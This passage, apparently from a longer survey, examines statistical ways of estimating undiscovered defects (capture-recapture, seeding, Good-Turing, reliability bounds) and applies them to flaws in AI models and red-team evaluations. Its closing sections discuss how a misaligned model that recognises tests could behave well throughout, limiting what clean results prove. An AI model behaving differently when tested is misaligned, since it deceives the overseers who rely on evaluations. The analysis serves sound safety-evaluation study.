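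A test on the 420 taxis of Edinburgh was harder because in most of its 14 sets of sightings, observers saw few taxis more than once. The jackknife estimates were all below the true total and averaged about 285. Chao's estimates averaged about 399 but ranged from 253 to 691. The inequality holds for expected counts, so an estimate from one sample can exceed the true total. Chao recommends the formula when most captures are of animals caught once or twice. In simulations with ten searches, Chao found that the jackknife usually did better.

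Chao's formula also assumes that a given defect is equally easy for every reviewer to find. The interface specialist in the earlier example violates this assumption, and the formula gives a "lower bound" of about 15 remaining defects when only about two remain. In inspections, however, estimates have usually been too low, as Padberg notes in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*.

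### Seeding

Mills had suggested another way of marking defects in 1972. Someone plants known defects in a program before testing begins, and the share of them that the testers find indicates how thorough the testing was. If s is the number planted, r the number of planted defects recovered and n the number of natural defects found, the estimated number of natural defects is

N = ns/r.

Suppose engineers plant 20 defects, and the testers find 16 of them, or 80%, together with 40 natural ones. If the testers also found 80% of the natural defects, there were 50 in total, and 10 remain. Chance also affects this estimate. Finding 14 planted defects would have implied about 17 remaining natural ones, and finding 18 would have implied about four.

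Seeding needs only one team of testers, so it doesn't depend on two searches being independent, but the planted defects must be as hard to find as the natural ones. If testers find planted defects with probability q and natural ones with probability p, the formula gives about N × p/q instead of N. In the example, q is 0.8. If p were only 0.4, the program would have had 100 natural defects, and 60 would remain instead of the estimated 10.

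According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others argued in the 1980s that engineers struggle to plant realistic defects and that the planted ones are much easier to find. That makes q, the probability of finding a planted defect, larger than p, the probability of finding a real one, so the estimate of missed defects is too low.

One remedy is to reuse real mistakes. For the NASA experiments, researchers put back defects that developers had made in the same documents and later corrected. These are more realistic than invented defects, but somebody had already found each of them, so they cannot include the defects that everyone has missed, which may be harder to find. The same limitation applies to flaws planted in AI models, since researchers can only plant kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

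### Two documents with the same counts

The errors so far come from using the wrong model. More reviewers and larger samples may not let an engineer learn how detection probabilities vary and correct for it. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that populations of very different sizes can lead to essentially the same observations, however large the sample is.

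Link's reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives an example that works for four reviewers and two documents. The first document has 256 defects. Each reviewer has a 1/4 chance of finding each of 192 defects and a 3/4 chance of finding each of the other 64. The second document has 384 defects, whose detection probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2. About 28% of these defects have a detection probability below 0.05.

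| Expected number of defects | Document with 256 | Document with 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by exactly one reviewer | 84 | 84 |
| Found by exactly two | 54 | 54 |
| Found by exactly three | 36 | 36 |
| Found by all four | 21 | 21 |
| Found in all | 195 | 195 |
| Missed by all four | 61 | 189 |

Inspecting either document has the same expected results, but more than three times as many defects remain in the larger one. The simple jackknife formula estimates a total of 258 defects for both, which is nearly right for the smaller document and far too low for the larger.

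The counts match because the expected numbers of defects found by one, two, three and four reviewers depend only on four sums. In both documents, the detection probabilities of all the defects add up to 96, their squares to 48, their cubes to 30 and their fourth powers to 21. These sums don't determine the total number of defects, which can differ between the documents if enough of the extra defects are hard to find.

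A fifth reviewer would add a fifth sum but help little in practice, because they would find an average of 15.4 new defects in the smaller document and 15.8 in the larger one. Link's argument also applies to any other fixed number of reviewers, with a different pair of populations.

The documents are, in principle, slightly distinguishable. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, point out that the number of defects found varies differently around its average of 195. They simulated both cases and used this difference to guess which population had produced each set of counts. They guessed correctly 76% of the time when the smaller population was the true one, but only 41% when the larger one was.

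### Assumptions that would settle the total

Defects that nobody can find, like the unreportable flaws in the earlier example, are the simplest case of this problem. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) observes that analysts usually dismiss it by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population.

Even with such defects excluded, capture counts may not determine how many were missed. Link describes two populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six searches. Both have the same expected capture counts, but for every 100 animals seen, one population has about 22 unseen and the other about 15.

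Holzmann and colleagues defend the models on narrower grounds. They prove that the counts do determine the total if the analyst knows which family of distributions the detection probabilities come from. Three searches are enough for beta distributions. If the population has at most m groups, each with its own detection probability, 2m searches are necessary and sufficient.

Four reviewers therefore satisfy the condition for both documents in the table. An analyst who assumes two groups estimates a total of 256, while one who assumes a beta distribution estimates 384, and neither can use the counts to justify one assumption over the other. Link replies that analysts generally choose a family for convenience and cannot test the choice. Link's position seems stronger for software, and stronger still for AI models, because developers have little basis for knowing how hard their undiscovered flaws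 are to find.

The jackknife has the same difficulty, although statisticians call it nonparametric because it does not specify a family of distributions. Link shows that it relies on a less visible assumption about how the expected shortfall shrinks as the number of searches grows. Populations made up of a few distinct groups violate that assumption.

More recent methods also need such an assumption. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), treating unequal capture probabilities as equal may bias the estimated total in arbitrary ways. The paper's goal is still to find an assumption that is both plausible and flexible enough to determine the total.

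### What the counts can support

Link concluded that without strong assumptions, an analyst can infer essentially nothing about the number of unseen defects from the observed counts. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, calls this too pessimistic, because the counts support a lower bound. The expected counts in the table rule out a population smaller than 256. Chao's simpler formula gives a slightly looser bound of 244. There is no upper bound, because there could always be more defects that are almost impossible to find.

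A lower bound can still be useful. Mao imagines a survey that has identified 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs. Health officials would benefit from knowing with 95% confidence that there are at least 30,000, even if nobody could say how many more. Similarly, a bound showing that many defects remain could justify delaying a release. A low bound would not justify going ahead, because any number of hard-to-find defects could still remain.

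Chao's lower bound can be far below the true number of remaining flaws. Suppose developers question the same version of the earlier twenty-flaw model five times, and each round is an independent search with the detection probabilities given earlier. Using the expected counts, Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 0.9 remaining flaws, but about seven remain.

Since no method can recover the full total, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number of individuals whose capture probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In their simulations, these estimates were much less uncertain and had lower average error, even when judged against the whole population. For an AI model, developers might estimate the number of flaws that have at least a 10% chance of detection in each search. They would have to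 say separately how much harm a flaw below that threshold could do.

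## Estimating the chance of a new failure instead of the number of defects

The number of defects in a program is hard to estimate because some are almost impossible to trigger, but those defects also cause almost no failures. Engineers can therefore avoid much of the difficulty by estimating how likely the program is to fail in a new way, instead of how many defects it still has. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen before.

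### Kinds seen exactly once

The usual estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a company traces 200 failures to 30 defects, 12 of which caused one failure each. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/200, or a 6% chance that the next failure will come from a new defect.

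To see why this works, let p_i be the probability that any one observation is of kind i. Kind i appears exactly once in n + 1 observations with probability (n + 1)p_i(1 − p_i)^n, because its one appearance could come in any of n + 1 places. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives the expected share of observations whose kind appears only once:

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n.

The same sum is the expected missing mass after n observations, since kind i is absent from all n with probability (1 − p_i)^n and appears next with probability p_i. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states this as an exact identity. The identity holds regardless of how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but the observations must be independent draws from a source that does not change.

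Dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of observations, n, slightly overestimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next observation is a new type of failure. On average, the result equals the missing mass after n − 1 observations, not n. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the average excess between zero and 1/n.

In the earlier model with twenty flaws, this quantity is much easier to estimate than the total. If developers question the same version five times, an average of about 2.9 flaws turn up exactly once. Dividing by five predicts 0.58 new flaws in a sixth questioning, while the true expected number is 0.38. Chao's lower bound, from the same five questionings, was far below the number of flaws remaining. But the three unreportable flaws add nothing to either 0.58 or 0.38, even though they might do harm in use.

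### Machine-generated tests

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and each path through the code as a species. In one trial, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours, 447 paths had come up exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had come up exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million.

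No input crashed the library. Böhme sorted inputs by their path and by whether they crashed. Counting only kinds of crash would have given an estimate of zero, which nobody should believe. Since no crash had occurred, any crashing input would be of a new kind, so a crash could be no more likely than an input of a new kind. The estimated chance of a new kind, 8 in ten million, is therefore an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the library.

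AI developers could do the same with a model's harmless behaviour by sorting all its transcripts into kinds and counting the kinds seen only once. The limit would cover only misbehaviour they can recognise, because a misaligned transcript that looks like a familiar harmless one would count as familiar. If the kinds are very narrow, almost every transcript is new and the limit is close to 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the estimate to deployed machine-learning systems and includes situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

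Böhme's figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it produces only small files, the figures don't apply to large ones. AFL also makes new inputs by altering those that led to new paths, so the probabilities shift during the test. Ten minutes into the trial, Böhme's method forecast that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute point, but it covered 83.3%. Böhme expects such shifts to shrink as discoveries slow down. People who search for flaws in AI models also follow up whatever has just worked, so their finds are not independent draws either.

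Chance limits the precision even when the draws are independent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* restates a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. With 95% confidence, the estimate from N observations is within

1/N + 2.42√(ln 80 / N)

of the true missing mass. That is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 observations. For Böhme's 63.6 million inputs it is about 6 in 10,000, roughly 90 times the estimate itself. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but a developer who needs a guarantee of a very low risk cannot get it from this formula.

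### Reports from users

A fuzzer's inputs do not show how people use a program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the estimate to reports from people who try a program before its release. If s defects each appear in exactly one of n reports, the paper proposes s/n as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will meet an undiscovered defect.

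The estimate is an upper bound only on average. A simulation compared it with the true missing mass for a program with 20 defects, each equally likely to be the subject of any report.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

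With 25 reports, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples, so a company that treated it as an upper bound would have understated its risk nearly half the time.

The "bound" held in 89% of the samples of 100 reports mainly because, in about 89% of them, users had already reported all 20 defects and there was no risk left to understate. When one defect was missing, the true value was 5%, and the estimate could reach that only if at least five defects had exactly one report each. The expected number of such defects was less than one. The "bound" therefore failed in nearly every sample where an undiscovered defect remained.

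Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, which would turn the estimate into a real bound. But with 25 reports, the margin from the formula above is more than 100 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on the denominator. Suppose 10,000 sessions produce 25 failures, users report all of them, and seven defects appear once each. Then the chance that the next failure will come from a new defect is 7/25, or 28%, while the chance that the next session will meet one is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. This difference does not appear in the simulation because every simulated user meets exactly one defect. Similarly, a developer who counts only transcripts flagged by a monitor is estimating the chance that the next flag will be of a new kind, not the rate of new misbehaviour.

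The reports must also include every encounter with a defect. Users of public bug lists usually file each defect once, however many people have encountered it, so nearly every defect looks rare. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend automatic crash records.

### Defects hidden behind other defects

Some defects stop a program before it can reach others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a defect to a closed door and argue that their estimate covers any defects behind it. Only users who reach the first defect could encounter the ones behind it, so the hidden defects cannot affect more users than the first one does.

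That inequality is correct, but s/n estimates the share of users who would meet defects that nobody has found yet. Once many users have reported the door, it is a known defect, so its share of users is not part of the missing mass. After programmers fix it, those users continue into code that nobody has been able to test.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 sessions crash when the user tries to import a file, and five other defects appear once each. The estimated chance that a session reveals a new defect is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Programmers fix the crash, and the next part of the import code turns out to corrupt every file. Now 30% of sessions run into a new defect, sixty times the estimate.

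Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the estimate as a snapshot of the current program and make no claim about the next version. This keeps their argument consistent but removes most of its practical value, since companies normally repair the defects that users report and then release the repaired program. A safer limit for the repaired program would add the share of sessions that the repaired defects used to stop. In the example this gives 30.5%, which falls only as people use the repaired part.

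Even the safer limit assumes that the repair changed nothing in the other sessions. That may be true of a small correction to a program, but retraining an AI model can change its behaviour anywhere. Developers would therefore have to collect new observations for each new version.

### A limit based on the number of defects

Good-Turing estimates depend on seeing some defects more than once. If programmers fix each defect at its first failure, no defect can appear twice, so the method lacks the data it needs. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit for this situation.

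Suppose a defect causes failures at rate λ. It gets through T hours of use without causing one with probability e^(−λT), and if it does, it goes on contributing λ to the failure rate. Its expected contribution after T hours is therefore

λe^(−λT).

A large λ makes this small because programmers have probably removed the defect by then, and a small λ makes it small because the defect hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case is in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and at that rate the contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No defect can contribute more than this on average, so a program that started with N defects has an expected failure rate of at most

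N/(eT).

With 100 defects and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.037 failures per hour, or one failure every 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, the limit is one failure every 270 hours. Engineers can calculate this limit without knowing how often each defect causes failures.

They do need N, or a figure safely above it, but capture-recapture provides only a lower bound. Bishop and Bloomfield propose estimating N from other evidence, such as the length of the program. AI developers have no comparable record of how many misaligned dispositions a model of a given size tends to have.

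The formula limits the average failure rate, and any particular program may do worse. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give the example of a single defect with λ = 1/T. The defect has a 37% chance of surviving, which leaves a failure rate of 1/T, about 2.7 times the limit; otherwise it has been removed and the rate is zero.

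Like the basic growth models, the derivation assumes perfect, immediate repair and stable use. Some departures from these assumptions are easy to allow for. For example, if programmers need to see d failures before they can correct a defect, the limit becomes Nd/(eT).

Fixes that introduce new defects are harder to account for. A defect introduced at time t has been in use only since then, so the limit on its contribution to the failure rate is 1/(e(T − t)). Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this makes little difference in the long run, but it can make a large difference at first. In the example with 100 defects and 1,000 hours, one new defect introduced at hour 990 has a limit of 1/(10e), or 0.037 failures per hour, as much as all the original 100 together. Since retraining might introduce flaws anywhere in a model, a cautious developer would count operating time from zero after each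 round.

The limit has agreed reasonably well with records of real failures. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which contained 31 distinct faults, most of the waits between failures were longer than the limit implied. Only one wait was far too short, and it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. For a telephone exchange, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed 50% more faults than engineers had found. The exchange was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the limit implied, but its reliability dropped when companies installed it at new sites and used it differently.

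For such changes of use, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the limit by comparing how often each part of the code runs. It is unclear what in a neural network would correspond to a code segment.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Even a very small failure rate may be too high for a passenger aircraft's control software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

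Reliability growth models do not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. By the sixth bug, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008. They fitted a curve to these figures and extended it to the required level, about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs for a program that handles ten inputs per second. According to the curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

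AI developers can run many tests at once and need not run them in real time, but the number of tests required can still be very large. To see one failure in a system that just meets its requirement, they need, on average, about as many tests as the number of inputs the system will handle in use divided by the acceptable probability of any failure. If a model produces a million completions a day and its developers want no more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic one in a year, they would need about 3.5 billion realistic tests.

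A developer might hope to avoid this by pairing the model with a monitor and multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea in software, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, over 300 times as often, testers who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely see no joint failure and would not learn that the calculation was wrong. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would imply, but they could detect the excess only because the versions failed fairly often.

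Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers can conclude from a test without failures. They used a Bayesian calculation, which combines what an observer believed beforehand with the result of the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, a program that has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t with probability

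t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justifies even odds of another thousand. To justify even odds for a billion hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Knowing something about the defects helps only if there are very few. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case calculation gives at least a 75% chance of another t₀ without a failure if the program started with one defect. This minimum falls to 56% with two defects and 24% with five.

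Prior evidence could also come from the developer's record, but here too the gains are modest. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must, in effect, believe before testing that the software has that chance.

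They also found diminishing returns while programmers were still fixing defects. In one command-and-control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They argue that a better statistical model would not help, because the failure record contains too little information. Since a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, confidence in the latest version has to come mainly from running it for a long time after the last fix.

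In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held that testing cannot confirm some of the failure rates that regulators require. Faster computers had allowed engineers to simulate far more operation, so they worried less about the number of tests and more about whether the simulation was realistic and detected wrong results. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can confirm, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they would now put more emphasis on stating how confident an engineer is in each claim.

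### Reliability that nobody could have demonstrated

Aircraft software has turned out far more reliable than its tests could prove. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates that if each of 100 critical systems on an aircraft failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, roughly the lowest failure rate that testing can rule out, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number, from all causes, was about 40, so a system may still be safe even when the evidence for its safety is weak.

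Bishop argues that regulators should take repairs during use into account. If engineers have a probability p of fixing a fault each time it causes a failure, the fault causes 1/p failures on average before it is removed. N faults therefore cause at most N/p failures on average, however long the fleet flies. With one fault and p = 0.1, the limit is ten failures. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.01.

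This limit holds only if operators ground the fleet while engineers work on each fault, and if repairs add no new faults. Bishop also allows for delays in fixing. In the aviation example, the expected number of accidents rises to about 0.02 if each fix takes three months. Under this argument, the first passengers face a higher risk in exchange for a low average risk over the fleet's lifetime. Regulators had not accepted the argument when Bishop wrote.

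It would suit many ordinary failures of AI models, which users notice and developers can correct, but it works badly for a flaw that a model conceals. Developers cannot fix misbehaviour they never notice, so p is close to zero and N/p is very large. A low total number of failures is also little reassurance if the first one could be catastrophic.

### What clean tests of an AI model can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses from a model. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model responds harmfully to a share p of the test prompts. Under the other it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rp. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

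[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, testers need

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

clean prompts. With p = 1%, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the answer is 458. The table gives Kaur's figures for other cases, all with r = 0.5.

| Higher rate p | Odds fall twofold | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
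| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A tenfold change in the odds is not necessarily strong evidence that a model is harmless. In the 458-prompt case, both hypotheses describe a model that sometimes does harm. A model that does harm on 1% of prompts would pass all 458 about 1% of the time, and one that does harm on 0.5% would pass them all about 10% of the time. The result favours the lower rate by ten to one, but would be unusual under either.

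The right value of τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur calculates that τ should be 0.01. A set of 1,000 prompts is then enough when p is 1%, but far too small when p is 0.01%.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, then for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a result with no failures cannot halve the odds, again with r = 0.5. For a tenfold change, the same formula gives a limit of about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below such rates, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Some researchers try to extrapolate from near-failures.

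Real prompts are rarely independent, because testers write many variations on the same idea. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between responses within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 458 prompts provide only as much information as about 135 independent ones.

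Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts from a list with p = 0.1%. To know that a campaign is this good, testers have to try it on a model they know is unsafe. This is another form of seeding, and it has the same weakness if the known model is easier to catch than the one under test.

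All these calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A misaligned model that recognises a test might adopt one policy for all of it, and the results would then depend on that single decision. Kaur notes that no number of tests can then provide more information than that decision does. If a misaligned model has probability q of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, it will produce a clean result with probability at least q, so a clean result can lower the odds of misalignment by a factor of at most 1/q. If q is 0.5, a clean result can at most halve the odds, whether the testers use 458 prompts or 100,000.

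## How accurate the estimates have been in software

Researchers can't directly check an estimate of undiscovered defects because the true number is unknown. Instead, they have tested capture-recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. They have tested growth models on old failure records, using the earlier part of each record to forecast the last part. A different kind of check came in 2026, when AI tools found hundreds of security bugs in Firefox, a web browser that people had been testing for two decades.

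### Inspections of documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on the NASA inspections described earlier. The inspections covered four requirements documents in two versions each, with 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight professionals had read each version. The researchers formed every possible team from the people who had read the same version, so six readers gave 20 teams of three. They then compared the total estimated from each team's lists with the known total.

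Small teams gave estimates that were much too low. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true total.

| What the method allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal defects, equal inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Unequal inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Unequal defects (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the simplest method did best, although its assumptions are the least realistic. The jackknife is at a disadvantage here because it estimates the total by taking the number of defects found and adding half the number that only one inspector found. Its estimate can therefore never exceed one and a half times the number found, and it is always too low if the inspectors have found less than two thirds of the defects.

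The error is worse than these percentages suggest for anyone deciding whether to stop looking for defects, because the estimated total includes those already found. Suppose two inspectors read a document with 29 defects and each finds six, two of them the same. Together they have found ten, and the jackknife gives a total of 14, an error of −52%. This implies that four defects remain, but there are 19.

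Estimates were more accurate with larger teams. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), an earlier report on the same data, reports median errors of 5% to 16% for four or more inspectors when the method allows for some defects being easier to find than others. A 16% error can still matter. If a document has 29 defects, an estimate that is 16% too low is about 24, so a team that had found 20 would expect four more instead of nine.

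Chao's estimators usually had smaller median errors than the others, but their estimates were occasionally far too high. With three inspectors, the worst estimate by any method was 15 times the true total, and with four it was about four times. Chao's formula for defects that vary in how easy they are to find produced no estimate for 12.8% of the teams with fewer than four inspectors, because it needs at least one defect that exactly two inspectors found.

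The true errors may be even larger, because the known totals exclude defects that everyone missed. Briand and colleagues also mention a study in which inspectors simply judged what share of the defects they had found. The median error was zero, which compares well with the formulas, but large errors in both directions can also produce a median of zero.

### Correcting for past errors

If estimates are usually too low by about half, doubling them might correct the error. Briand and colleagues tried a correction of this kind, using the median error on seven of the documents to adjust the estimates for the eighth. The corrected estimates were close to the truth on average across all the documents, but they were often badly wrong for individual documents.

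Doubling an estimate that was correct makes it 100% too high, while doubling one that was 70% too low leaves it 40% too low. Doubling the estimates also doubles their random variation. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the standard deviation of the error rose from roughly 18 percentage points to 35. The correction is therefore least reliable where the original estimates are worst. AI developers would have the same problem if they used the average error on earlier models to correct the estimate for a new one.

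The estimates are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam used a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, and the estimates were too low. When they grouped the mistakes by how many readers had found them and estimated each group separately, one way of grouping still gave totals that were too low and another gave totals that were too high. In a later experiment with computer programs, Runeson and Wohlin got overestimates, which they attributed to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects. A manager who does not know how thorough an inspection was therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

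### Later inspection studies

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors, many more than the NASA study had. The sample-coverage estimators described earlier did better than the jackknife. In *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, a study from North Dakota State University, they also came within 5% to 20% of the actual count with the fewest inspectors. An estimate that is off by 20% would not help much in deciding whether to stop, because if inspectors have found 80% of the defects, an estimate that is 20% too low implies that none remain.

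The method is also unusable when a document contains too few defects. In *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, Walia and Carver (2008) found that the minimum is 10 to 23 defects, depending on the estimator. The model with twenty flaws in the earlier example would have too few for some estimators.

Most of these tests used planted defects. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, instead used requirements documents that students had written for a real project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they were still useful for deciding whether a document needed another inspection. With natural defects, though, researchers can compare an estimate only with the defects found by the end of the study, so some of the apparent overestimate could be defects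 that everyone missed.

Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed the first ten years of this research in 2004 and found that most software studies had evaluated estimators, and that the field still lacked experience of applying them. Experiments had shown which estimators tended to come closest, but researchers had not established that companies using them made better decisions. The upper end of an estimate's range matters most for a release decision, but Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) reported in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most of the research had concentrated on single best estimates instead of ranges.

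### Forecasting the rest of a failure record

A growth model can fit past failures closely and still forecast badly. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) tested eight models on both fit and forecasting, using 50 failure records, 22 from system testing, 10 from field use and 18 from open-source projects. The models were Musa-Okumoto, Goel-Okumoto, the S-shaped curve described earlier (the "delayed S-shaped" model) and five others with additional parameters.

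Each model was fitted to the first two thirds of a record and then used to forecast the remaining third. A model succeeded on a record if its curve fitted the first two thirds closely (an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and its forecast of the cumulative number of defects at the end of the record was within 10% of the actual number. The last column of the table gives the total number of successes.

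| Model | System testing (22) | Field use (10) | Open source (18) | All records (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Generalized Goel | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

No model met the forecasting standard on even half of the records. The difference between fitting and forecasting was clearest for Musa-Okumoto. When fitted to the complete records, it had an R² above 0.9 on all 50, but it met the forecasting standard on only 18. It forecast too many defects on the open-source records. In system testing, most of the less successful models forecast too few.

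By Ullah and colleagues' own counts, the Gompertz model succeeded on only eight of the 18 open-source records and the inflection model on only seven, yet they describe both as good predictors for all of them.

The standard is also lenient, because the cumulative number includes defects found before the forecast began. Suppose testers have found 80 defects when two thirds of the record is complete and 100 by the end. Any forecast from 90 to 110 would pass, so a model could predict as few as 10 or as many as 30 further defects when the correct number was 20. If the testers had already found 92, a model that predicted no further defects would pass.

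Even a perfect score would show only that a model could forecast what the same kind of search would find next. Defects still unreported when the record ended did not lower any model's score, although those are the ones an estimate of remaining defects is supposed to cover.

Earlier comparisons give little help to an engineer who must choose a model before the record is complete. In research that Ullah and colleagues review, Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues judged ten models by five criteria and found that the best model depended on the criterion. One study of three open-source products recommended a model based on the Weibull distribution, but another study that compared three models on five projects ranked the Weibull model last.

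Derek Jones, who has collected the public data on software failures, attributes such disagreements to a shortage of evidence. In Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024), he says that researchers have been looking for a general model since the early 1970s but lack the data to show that any one model consistently predicts better than the others. Nearly all the data behind the models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. He says researchers now routinely adjust an existing model slightly and fit it to a few tiny data sets. The literature search by Ullah and colleagues supports this account, since only 19 of the 2,100 papers they found contained failure records they could use.

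### Firefox after a stronger search

Before 2026, people seemed likely to have already found the worst defects in the Firefox browser. A member of Anthropic's red team, quoted in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), said that security researchers had examined Firefox for decades and fuzzers had tested it continuously. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025.

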